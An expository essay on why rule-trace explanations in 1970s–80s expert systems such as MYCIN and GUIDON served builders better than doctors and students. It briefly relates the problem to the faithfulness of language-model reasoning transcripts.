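# Why expert systems' rule-trace explanations failed users, and what this means for language models

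## What an expert system is and what its users may want explained

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice on a specialised problem, such as which bacterium is infecting a patient, by applying knowledge that its builders collected from human experts. Researchers built such programs for medicine, chemistry and other fields in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of the programs could explain their advice, usually by printing the rules they had used to reach it. These printouts worked well for the programs' builders but much less well for the intended users, doctors and students, and much of the research on explanation in the 1980s tried to find out why. The question matters again because language models now write out long stretches of apparent reasoning before they answer, and people read that text as an explanation.

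The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of the group's book about the program, divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and associations about the subject and an inference engine that applies them to the case at hand. MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of production rules of the form "if A and B, then conclude C". Shortliffe, the student whose dissertation grew out of the project, writes in *Details of the Consultation System* that the original program had 200 of these rules. By 1978 it had almost 500.

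Keeping the medical rules separate from the program that applied them let builders replace one set of rules with another. It also made explanation look easy. Each rule was meant to be a self-contained piece of medical knowledge, and the program could translate it from code into English. This made each rule what van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, called "a convenient unit for explanation purposes".

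### A two-rule program, traced by hand

Suppose a program advises householders, after a power cut, on whether the food in the freezer is still safe. It has two rules:

- Rule 1: IF the food has thawed, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that it is unsafe to eat.
- Rule 2: IF the power was off for more than two days, and nobody packed the freezer with ice, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the food has thawed.

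The numbers are certainty factors, which in MYCIN ran from −1 (known to be false) to 1 (known to be true), with 0 for no evidence or for evidence that balances out. The expert who supplied a rule also supplied its number. Van Melle describes certainty factors as only informally based on probability theory, although they look like probabilities. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. It was therefore hard to tell a user exactly what a .8 meant.

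The program runs as follows.

1. It starts with a goal, which is to establish whether the food is unsafe, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. Here that is only Rule 1.
2. Rule 1 depends on whether the food has thawed. The program has no information on this, so finding out becomes a subgoal, and the program retrieves Rule 2.
3. The first condition of Rule 2 concerns the power. No rule draws any conclusion about the power, so the program puts the question to the householder, who answers yes: it was off for more than two days.
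4. The second condition concerns the ice. The householder was away and is only fairly confident that nobody added any, and enters a certainty of .6.
5. Belief in the whole premise is as strong as its weakest condition, so .6. The program multiplies this by the .8 of Rule 2 and stores "the food has thawed" with a certainty of .48.
6. Rule 1 now applies. The program multiplies .48 by .9 and prints its conclusion: the food is unsafe (.43).

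This procedure is called backward chaining because the program works from the goal back through the rules to the data it needs. A forward-chaining program starts from the data and works through the rules toward conclusions. MYCIN mostly chained backward, partly for the doctors' convenience. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that this let the program ask the relevant questions itself, and the physician could generally answer in a word. The toy program also uses MYCIN's cut-off. Shortliffe reports that MYCIN treated a condition with a certainty of .2 or less as false, a threshold he says was chosen empirically.

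The program's line of reasoning is the series of steps by which it reached its answer, here from power cut to thawing to unsafe food. If the program prints Rule 2 and then Rule 1, the householder has a rule trace. The steps that a system presents to its user are the line of explanation, and in a rule trace they match the line of reasoning because the program prints what it ran. The two can also differ. A neighbour who had gone through the same two steps might say only that chicken goes off within hours in the warm, which leaves out the power cut and adds a fact about chicken that the neighbour didn't use to reach the answer. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes later researchers who thought programs should explain in this way, because people leave out steps they took and add arguments they never used.

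### Four questions about one answer

A householder looking at that .43 might want to know several things, and the rule trace properly explains only one of them. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) distinguishes explanations of the steps taken, the strategy behind them and the underlying causes. Lacave and Diez add that a user should be able to find out what the program would have concluded from different data. Together, these give four questions about the freezer.

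*What did the program do?* It used Rule 2 and then Rule 1, on two answers from the householder. The trace shows exactly this, so anyone can check whether the program misread an answer or used a rule it should not have.

*Why is that step sound?* Heat leaks through the freezer's walls from the warmer room until the ice in the food melts, and bacteria that the cold had kept from growing start to multiply. Neither rule contains this information, and the program doesn't need it to reach the same answer. A justification explains why a rule or step is sound. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, used the term "support knowledge" for the causes, facts and definitions that make a rule true.

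Without a justification for the rules, a user may follow wrong advice. Suppose the freezer stands in an unheated garage during a hard frost. The program prints the same two rules and the same .43. A householder who knows only the rules throws away good food, while one who knows that the heat comes from the room sees that Rule 2 does not apply. Justification therefore affects discrimination, the user's ability to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. For some rules, though, a justification may have been hard to obtain. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) described experts' knowledge as mostly good guesses and good practice, much of it private because the experts were unaware of having it.

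*Why did it take that step now?* The program asked about the power before the ice because Rule 2 lists the conditions in that order, and the engine tests them one at a time, stopping at the first that fails. Whoever wrote the rule may have had a good reason for the order that isn't recorded in the program, for instance that most power cuts are short, so the first question usually makes the second unnecessary. Southwick points out that designers build a problem-solving strategy into the order of rules and tasks, where the user cannot get at it. Giving the reason would take a strategic explanation, an account of the plan for choosing the next question or hypothesis. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the sequence of MYCIN's questions often seemed unfocused, and physicians complained that it differed from the one they were used to, so the builders added a fixed set of opening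 questions about each new culture or organism.

*What would change the answer?* If the power had come back within two days, Rule 2 would have failed and the program would have had no evidence of danger. The householder can see this from the trace. The answer would also disappear if confidence about the ice dropped to .25, but the householder would have to do some arithmetic to see why: .25 times .8 is .2, which the program counts as false. In a real system, it is harder to tell from a trace what would change the answer, because several rules may support one conclusion. MYCIN considered every rule that bore on a hypothesis, even after one had succeeded, so removing one premise might not change the advice. The reliable way to find out is to run the case again with the changed input.

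### Why the builders wanted explanation

Researchers called for explanation early, at first to help the people who would improve the programs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the Stanford group, credits an essay that Gorry published in 1973 about work at M.I.T. His colleagues' program used decision analysis, the formal weighing of probabilities and outcomes, to advise on acute kidney failure. It made good decisions, but Gorry thought the approach was too narrow to be the only basis for a program to help clinicians. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand and identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that the expert could correct them.

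The Stanford group read this and extended it. The chapter says the need for explanation seemed "immediately intuitive" for the eventual users of consultation systems as well as for the builders Gorry had discussed. This was a bigger step than it may have looked, because an expert correcting a program needs to find the bad rule, while a doctor with a patient needs to decide whether to follow the advice. It is not obvious that the same printout will do for both.

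The group still had reasons for this intuition. It had seen doctors reject earlier decision aids, and thought doctors disliked machines that stated conclusions as dogma. Its 1974 list of seven requirements for an acceptable program, reproduced in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, includes giving users enough information about the reasoning to decide whether to follow a recommendation. Doctors are also morally and legally responsible for what they do to patients, whoever or whatever advised them. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, expected that both experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain itself.

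In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −.45. These ratings don't show that doctors would prefer a fallible program that explains itself to a silent one that is always right, because Teach and Shortliffe didn't ask them to choose between the two. The doctors also came from two specific groups. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 belonged to or had ties with Stanford's medical school. Of all the doctors surveyed, 46% had no experience with computers. The survey is decent evidence that these doctors wanted explanations, but it provides no evidence that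 they wanted printed rules, or that reading such rules would improve anyone's decisions.

By the time the Stanford group looked back on its work, it had expanded its list of purposes for explanation to five: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion is a problem because an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept good advice may also persuade the doctor to accept bad advice. Southwick saw this danger in explanations that make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the means to refute it. He judged an explanation by whether it lets the user act on a conclusion or refute it, which is a much more demanding test than acceptance.

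### Who the users were

Three groups of people read these explanations, and they brought different knowledge to them.

Knowledge engineers built the systems. Feigenbaum, who popularised the term "knowledge engineer", describes one as someone who works intensively with an expert to draw out specialised knowledge and organise it for a program. His example is PUFF, which interprets breathing tests. Engineers took MYCIN's inference engine without its medical rules and added 55 rules about lung disease, which they extracted from one specialist with the help of 100 cases. This took under 50 hours of the specialist's time, and on 150 further cases PUFF and the specialist agreed about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match was required. During development, wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules sometimes surprised the specialist. A rule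 trace is almost ideal in that situation, since the fault lies in some rule and the trace lists the candidates. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the Stanford group's chapter on the process, one purpose of MYCIN's explanation facility was to help experts understand a faulty line of reasoning well enough to correct the rules. Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk that the group used the facility every day to refine its models.

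The intended routine users were practitioners, who in MYCIN's case were physicians. They knew medicine but had not seen the rule base, and they had a patient waiting. The third group, students, could not be expected to know most of the rules already, so a printed rule might be new to them, and without a justification they had to take it on trust.

All four questions about the freezer are ones a person would ask to understand a finished answer. Cognitive engineers, who study how people and machines perform together at real work, start earlier, with what the person already knows, how much time there is and who else is involved. They judge a machine by what it and the person achieve together. Some of them, including David Woods, came to object to having a machine offer a solution that a person then accepts or rejects. Clancey, who later designed work systems at NASA, moved towards a similar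 view. He argued in the same talk that the setting and people's roles limit what an explanation can do, so a decision due within seconds allows far less explanation than long-term planning does, and he remarked that an explanation module would not have kept the Boeing 737 Max 8 from crashing.

### Reasoning transcripts

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a text one word or word fragment at a time. Before answering a question, current models often write out some working, in which they restate the problem, try a step and perhaps go back on it. This text is called a reasoning transcript, or chain of thought. Like a rule trace, it lays out steps in order, in readable English, and ends with a conclusion. It can also influence the answer, because the model draws on the text it has already written as it produces each new word. But MYCIN's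 trace was a record of the rules the program had used, whereas a model produces its transcript by the same word-by-word process as its answer, and the transcript is not a log of the underlying computation. Readers of a transcript therefore have to ask about its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact produced the answer, which readers of MYCIN's trace could more or less take for granted.

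## MYCIN: answering questions by replaying rules

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe gave an early version of the program a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code for the rule it was working on. At the group's weekly meetings, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people pointed out that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for whatever question was on the screen. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat, and added a companion command, HOW. The facility was highly polished by late 1976, but it still gave physicians a much improved version of a programmer's tool.

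### From code to English

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the machinery. MYCIN's builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitives, small functions such as SAME, which tests whether an object has a given property, and CONCLUDE, which records a conclusion about it. Rule 9 uses SAME twice and CONCLUDE once. In English, the rule is: if the organism is gram-negative (a result on a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is Neisseria.

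Each primitive came with a template, a pattern with blanks. The template for CONCLUDE had blanks for the object, the property, its value, the certainty of the premise and the rule's own certainty factor. To print a rule, the program filled the blanks with English names for the terms in the code. Builders could therefore add a rule made from existing primitives without writing a separate description of it. The program also used the templates to search its rules. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, it searched its stored list of rules about identity for those with Neisseria in the value blank.

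MYCIN had no comparable way of reading its own inference engine. Instead, its programmers wrote what they knew about the engine into "specialists", routines that each answered one type of question. A specialist could report that a rule had failed, or that the engine had never tried it, but had no statement of the diagnostic plan to draw on. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the group's book, concedes that the rules and the engine together embodied a strategy of diagnosis "that is never explicit". In his later program NEOMYCIN, Clancey tried to make that strategy explicit.

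The specialists also needed a record of the case, which the program built during the consultation as a history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded which question the program asked to pursue it, which rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. The node for a subgoal went under the rule that had called for it. In a history tree for the freezer program, "is the food unsafe?" would be at the top with Rule 1, "has it thawed?" below it with Rule 2, and the householder's two answers at the bottom.

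### Question 15

Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which a physician has answered fourteen questions about a patient with bacteria in the blood. The program then asks whether the patient caught the infection with ORGANISM-1 in hospital, and the physician types WHY.

The program first prints its interpretation of WHY, because the word is ambiguous and the builders wanted to avoid serious language processing here. It then prints the goal one level up in the history tree, determining the category of the organism, and Rule 37, which links the question to that goal. It lists the conditions it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), separately from the one still open, that the patient did not catch it in hospital. If that condition also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the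 organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The program prints the rule's second conclusion, weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, last because it doesn't bear on the current goal.

Asking WHY a second time moves the explanation up another level. The program needs the category to identify the organism, and Rule 3 connects the two. One of the rule's two conditions, that the culture came from a normally sterile source, already holds. The other requires the organism to match at least one member of its category on properties that the printout gives as "air conformation". If it does, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that each matching member is the organism.

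The HOW command moves down the tree. Every line of the printout has a number, and the physician types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. The program used rule 27, which gave a certainty of .8 to facultative and .2 to anaerobic. If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. The branch ends there because the physician supplied the fact.

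With four short commands, the physician can see two rules above the question, the origin of two facts below it, and what a "no" to question 15 would do. But the physician can't learn from the printout why the place where someone catches an infection helps identify the family of bacteria that caused it, or why the question comes fifteenth. Rule 3 is also hard to understand for anyone who didn't write it. It seems to be mostly a bookkeeping step that turns a family of bacteria into a list of candidate species.

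### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW were part of what Scott and colleagues call the reasoning status checker, which worked only during a consultation. The other half of the facility, the general question answerer, also worked afterwards and accepted questions typed in English. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. If a user asked when MYCIN decides that an organism is a contaminant (a stray microbe that got into the sample), the program replaced each word with a standard synonym, matched the result against its patterns to classify the question, and scored the remaining words to find the medical properties they most strongly suggested. It then looked up the rules that draw conclusions about contaminants, listed ten rule numbers, and prompted the user to choose which to see.

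MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it retrieved Rule 33, the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus, and on request reported that the rule requires a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, says that traces handle such questions badly because they record only the rules that succeeded. MYCIN partly avoided this problem because its history tree also kept the rules that failed, and its specialists could search the rule base for relevant rules it had never tried. But it still faced a more basic problem that Gilbert raises, which is that there are indefinitely many reasons why something did not happen, and a program needs some way to pick the ones worth mentioning.

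An exchange about a blood count shows the difficulty. The user asked whether MYCIN had found out about the count. MYCIN replied that it had never had reason to, and would have needed the count only for Rule 109. The user then asked about Rule 109, which helps decide whether the organism is a contaminant. MYCIN had had no reason to find that out either. When the user asked why not, MYCIN listed six rules, none of which had succeeded. The user chose Rule 159 and learned that it had failed because its first condition, a suspicion of one particular bacterium, did not hold. Scott and colleagues correctly offer this as evidence that users could get as much information as they wanted. But a human colleague would probably have said in one sentence that nothing pointed to contamination, so the blood count didn't matter.

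### Useful to the builder, laborious for the doctor

The trace is hard to fault as a report of what the program did. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe criticise MYCIN's answers at some length but accept that they accurately describe part of its reasoning. Someone correcting the rules needs that accuracy. For example, when asked how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed Rules 21, 84 and 3 with the running certainty after each (.47, .55 and .74). It added that the user had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3 in answer to question 9. An expert who thinks .74 is too high can see which rules to inspect, and that Rule 3 alone raised the certainty by .19.

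Gilbert explains why the same printout is less useful to others. A trace covers one case, with that patient's values filled in. To learn anything general from it, a reader must work out which details mattered to the conclusion, and that takes a fair knowledge of the rules behind it. The engineer who wrote the rules has this knowledge, but a typical user would need the rules as well as the trace.

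Gilbert also collects the common complaints about early traces. They followed the structure of the knowledge base, whether or not that order made sense to a reader. They reported internal operations such as arithmetic, and repeated a deduction each time it occurred. They were too detailed for someone who wanted an overview, and were not adapted to what that person already knew. Several of these faults appear in MYCIN's answers. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that a culture came from a sterile source, the reply cited Rule 189, gave the cumulative certainty factor and noted that the last question before the conclusion was number 7. The question number might help a programmer, but it seems of little use to a physician.

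Each of MYCIN's answers gave too much detail about one step and nothing about the overall argument. Wallis and Shortliffe note that answers usually rested on a single rule, so anyone who wanted the whole argument had to ask for all the rules and piece it together. A user could type a number after WHY to get a summary spanning several rules, but people seldom did, and Wallis and Shortliffe thought the program should determine automatically when a summary was appropriate.

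When the Stanford group reviewed examples of poor answers in 1979 and 1980, it found problems with the questions too. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that MYCIN could not use earlier exchanges to interpret a question, so users had to specify each one in full. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what was already known about the patient. The group also blamed the lack of support knowledge, the problem Clancey met when he tried to teach students from the rules.

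People asked the MYCIN group why it didn't publish the system's rules as a service to physicians and medical students. *Major Lessons from This Work* answers that this would be no service, because the rules omit many causal mechanisms, do not separate the key factors from those that merely set the context, and are "not readable as text". The chapter adds, fairly, that the rules make more sense in use than in isolation. But MYCIN printed these same rules, one at a time, when a physician asked for an explanation.

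### Editing the trace

Researchers first tried to fix the trace by cutting it down to what the reader needed. BLAH, a program that Weiner described in 1980, held two views of its knowledge base, one for the system and one for the user. According to Gilbert, BLAH began with the full trace and deleted every assertion and deduction in the user's view, on the assumption that the user already knew them. It then rearranged the rest, for instance by breaking a complicated explanation into smaller ones with linking phrases, and passed the result to a text generator. It could also explain why it recommended one option over another. Its rules for rearranging came from studies of how people explain decisions and plans to one another. People tend to give the differences between alternatives before the similarities, so BLAH did too.

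In the freezer example, if the user's view contained the rule that thawed food is unsafe, the explanation would leave it out and mention only the power cut and the missing ice. It would be shorter and still accurate. But this depends on the user's view being right, and Gilbert doubted that programs could learn much about their users. An ordinary session with a computer gives so little evidence about the user that a program can choose only among a few crude stereotypes.

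Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype instead asks users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. Whoever builds the knowledge base gives each concept one number for complexity and another for importance. The program works through the chain of reasoning as follows.

1. It sets a detail level, by default two points above the user's expertise.
2. It keeps each concept whose complexity lies between the expertise and the detail level, inclusive.
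3. It also keeps any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise, however simple or complex it is.
4. It always keeps the two ends of the chain, and it bridges gaps by stating that one surviving concept causes the next.
5. If the user asks for more detail, it raises the detail level by two and starts again.

Rules also have complexity ratings. When a rule is too complex for the user but connects two concepts the user can follow, the program adds a short stored text about the mechanism.

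Their example is a chain from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. The table applies the procedure to three requests for an explanation.

| Concept in the chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical signal in cells) | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
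| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | – | – | shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | shown | shown |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | shown | shown | shown |
| More calcium in urine | 7 | 4 | – | shown | shown |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown | shown |

High blood calcium is too simple for a user at level 6 and is included only because it is important. In the table, the relative beginner gets a chain of three concepts and the more expert user gets six, because the scheme treats expertise as a sign that someone wants harder material. This assumption is awkward, since a specialist in a hurry might well prefer the short version. Wallis and Shortliffe considered a separate setting to limit the number of steps but did not implement it.

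Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype used a chain of causes, many of which MYCIN's rules left out, so pruning MYCIN's trace could not have recovered them. The prototype was an early experiment with hand-set ratings and no English interface, and they report no trial with users. It shows that a program can vary the length and difficulty of an explanation without making up steps, but it is unknown whether this helped readers judge advice better.

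### Good advice, and what doctors said they wanted

Poor advice doesn't explain MYCIN's fate. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with clinicians' for ten cases of meningitis, before anyone had identified the microbe responsible. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists classed each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They did not know who had written which prescription or that one of the prescribers was a program.

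Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings. The evaluators found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of them, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 57.5% for the actual treatment and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable microbe, as did only three of the five specialists. The best specialist scored 62.5%, just two ratings behind MYCIN, so ten cases are too few to conclude that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but it evidently performed at about their level.

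The evaluators in the study saw finished prescriptions without explanations, and no physician had to decide whether to follow the program's advice. The results suggest that this decision matters, because an outside expert rejected MYCIN's proposal in 35% of the ratings. Nobody tested whether reading MYCIN's rules would have helped a less expert doctor spot the same cases.

Teach and Shortliffe's survey, in which physicians ranked explanation first, came in 1980, after work on MYCIN's medical knowledge had stopped. Besides having physicians rate what a program should do, it asked which of eight uses of computers were acceptable and how likely 17 possible effects on medical practice were. The researchers got replies from 90% of the physicians registered for the computing course, but from only 61 of the 149 others they approached (41%). About half the attendees filled in the questionnaire again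 after the two-day course. Their average demand had risen from .44 to .72, but the order of their priorities stayed the same.

Access at any time and place received the second-highest rating, 1.14. Needing little effort to learn or use scored only .35, and accepting spoken commands instead of typing scored .26. Of the 17 possible effects, physicians thought such programs were least likely to waste their time. They were probably not thinking of a program like MYCIN, which asked 50 or 60 questions and required typed answers. *Major Lessons from This Work* takes the survey as confirmation that explanations are necessary for acceptance, but a list of stated wishes can't establish that.

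### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

The builders had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, says that the program was fully operational and that a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra effort. They held back because they expected physicians to reject MYCIN for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice.

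Time was the most obvious obstacle to using MYCIN. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that were already on other computers at Stanford. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Most doctors also didn't feel that they needed the help. The group had evidence that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but the physicians seemed satisfied with their choices.

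The project itself had other obstacles. MYCIN ran only in a dialect of LISP, on research computers that hospitals didn't have and that could not have given doctors reliable service, and nobody on the team wanted to rewrite it. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford. Medical funders expected a finished product, while other funders did not accept that the medical and the computing research were both essential. The researchers had also lost enthusiasm because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system. From late 1978 they kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge out of date.

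MYCIN's history is therefore weak evidence for or against explanation. Doctors never used the program in routine care, so they did not abandon it over unhelpful traces, and nobody found out whether the traces would have won them over. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that only controlled studies in a clinic could have shown that explanations made a difference, and that the group had relied on intuition instead.

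The group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around the clinic's routine. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy and replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand. Doctors could enter what they thought relevant, in any order, and a session took five to seven minutes. The system went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981.

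## GUIDON: what MYCIN's rules could not teach students

Almost from the start, the Stanford group expected students to learn from MYCIN. In 1974 Shortliffe predicted that medical students in their clinical years would make up a large share of its regular users. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, another chapter of the group's book, the group believed that MYCIN's rules and tables already contained the medical knowledge a student needed, so a tutoring program would only have to add knowledge of how to teach. Clancey set out to supply that knowledge for his doctoral thesis. His program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979, and he mainly learned from it how much MYCIN's rules left out.

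### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

Students, like physicians, could already type WHY and HOW during a MYCIN consultation. But in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey considered MYCIN a passive teacher, because a student would have to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover all the reasoning paths it had considered. GUIDON instead had the student diagnose a case that MYCIN had already solved. The student read a short description of the patient, asked for more data and proposed hypotheses, and GUIDON compared each move with what MYCIN had asked or would have concluded from the same evidence. GUIDON drew its medical knowledge from MYCIN's rules and used about 200 tutoring rules to choose what to say and when.

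GUIDON could use what a student left out to infer which rules the student had applied. In one sample session, a student working on a case of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, suggests three bacteria, including *Pseudomonas*. Three MYCIN rules point to *Pseudomonas* in this case, because the patient has serious burns, has a low white blood cell count and caught the infection in hospital. The rules about the blood count and the hospital also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student hasn't mentioned. GUIDON therefore assumes that the student used only the rule about burns, and asks which facts in the case suggest the two missing bacteria.

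This method treats MYCIN's rules as a list of things the student either knows or doesn't, and it failed when a student reasoned differently. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the session that became his pivotal example. GUIDON asks which organisms might be causing the infection. The student answers *Neisseria* and gives the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age, 34, is not evidence for *Neisseria*.

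Clancey was surprised, because MYCIN had a rule that linked ages between 15 and 55 to this bacterium. But MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected whatever reason the student gave. The student had probably guessed meningitis from a few early facts and thought of *Neisseria* on hearing the age. Clancey thought this was reasonable. To respond properly, GUIDON would have needed information about which condition in the rule was the actual evidence, and why a person might think of a disease before working through everything above it.

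The teaching machinery worked fairly well. With a few changes, Clancey got the same tutoring rules to discuss structural engineering, using another expert system's rules, in about an hour. Other researchers had already started to ask about the medical rules. In 1978 John Seely Brown, who had built early tutoring programs, told the group that the expertise had to involve more than a chain of inferences, and asked what makes a rule "click". In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) admitted that he had thought of GUIDON as a mere application of MYCIN's explanation facility, and that it was "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student.

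### The steroids rule

The paper asks what a rule author knows that the finished rule doesn't contain. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the same work, answers with RULE543, which in slightly simplified form reads:

- IF the infection that requires therapy is meningitis, and only circumstantial evidence is available, and the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
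- THEN there is evidence that the organism causing it is *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

Circumstantial evidence here means facts about the patient, as opposed to bacteria that the laboratory has actually seen.

The rule is sound because steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, which is called the rule's support knowledge.

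The rule author also knew which larger categories the items in the rule belonged to. Clancey calls this structural knowledge. Taking steroids is one of several things, including pregnancy, that make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Anyone who knows both categories can see RULE543 as one case of the broader rule that, in bacterial meningitis, a compromised host suggests unusual organisms.

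Finally, there is the strategy that makes a doctor think of steroids in the first place. In Clancey's version, a doctor who is still working out which diseases are possible should look for facts that would widen the list. This advice mentions neither steroids nor bacteria, so a student could use it on a patient with a different illness.

A sample consultation shows how much of this a user could learn from the trace. MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, and the user types WHY three times. MYCIN first cites Rule 343, which says that if Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed. It next cites Rule 395, which says that if Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third answer is Rule 543. When the user answers no to the original question, MYCIN concludes that Smith has had no steroids without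 asking about them.

This is an efficient way to question a doctor, because one broad question can make several narrower ones unnecessary. But the trace is a poor way to teach a student. The student has to infer that steroids suppress the immune system from a rule which says that a patient whose immune system is not suppressed is not taking steroids. The trace also doesn't show that the broad question came first in order to reduce the number of questions.

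### Conditions that are there to stop a question

Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, the patient is older than 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

Only the last condition is evidence for these bacteria. The first three set the context and recur in about 40 rules about meningitis. The fourth, which Clancey calls a screening clause, keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It assumes that people of 17 and under are not alcoholics, and the rule treats this social assumption as certain. Clancey thought such an assumption should carry a certainty factor like any other uncertain claim. Suppose a 16-year-old who drinks heavily arrives with meningitis. The rule fails at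 the fourth condition, so MYCIN doesn't ask about alcohol for this rule. Anyone who inspects the failure learns only that the patient is too young, and could mistake the social assumption for a medical fact about age and *Diplococcus*.

MYCIN's rules put one condition before another for several unrelated reasons. One rule checks that a complete blood count is available before it checks the white cell count, because the white cell count is part of the complete blood count. Another asks about surgery before neurosurgery, because neurosurgery is a kind of surgery. The rule language had no way to label these relations, so the conditions all looked alike on the page and GUIDON could not distinguish them. In the rule about *Neisseria*, age is evidence, while in the rule about alcoholism it only prevents a pointless question. A physician would see the difference at once, but a student might not.

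### Meaningful order and accidental order

As with the freezer rules, whoever wrote a MYCIN rule determined the order in which the program tested the rule's conditions. But MYCIN tried the rules for any one goal in numerical order, which reflected only when each rule was added.

MYCIN's rule writers often had good reasons for the order of a rule's conditions. RULE543 checks whether the infection is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, as most doctors would. The conditions could logically come in any order, but so many rules open the same way that their order amounts to a plan. Clancey reconstructed this plan by listing MYCIN's goals in the order in which it settled them. MYCIN first establishes whether there is an infection, then which infection, then, after dealing with any laboratory cultures, whether the infection is bacterial and which bacteria to treat. The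 plan goes from the general to the specific, and a student could usefully copy it, but no part of the rule base states it.

Below this level, the order of the rules was, in Clancey's words, "fixed, but completely arbitrary". In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is an alcoholic and, four questions later, whether the patient's spleen has been removed. Both questions bear on *Diplococcus*, but the three in between, about infection in hospital, an inflamed throat and an ear infection, concern another bacterium. A doctor would normally finish asking about one suspected bacterium before turning to the next.

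The trace presents both kinds of order in the same way. It puts meningitis before bacterial infection because an author thought it should come first, but alcoholism before steroids only because 535 is less than 543. A student who looks for a lesson in the sequence will wrongly learn that alcoholism should come before steroids. A tutor that uses MYCIN's sequence as its standard may likewise correct a student whose order is sensible.

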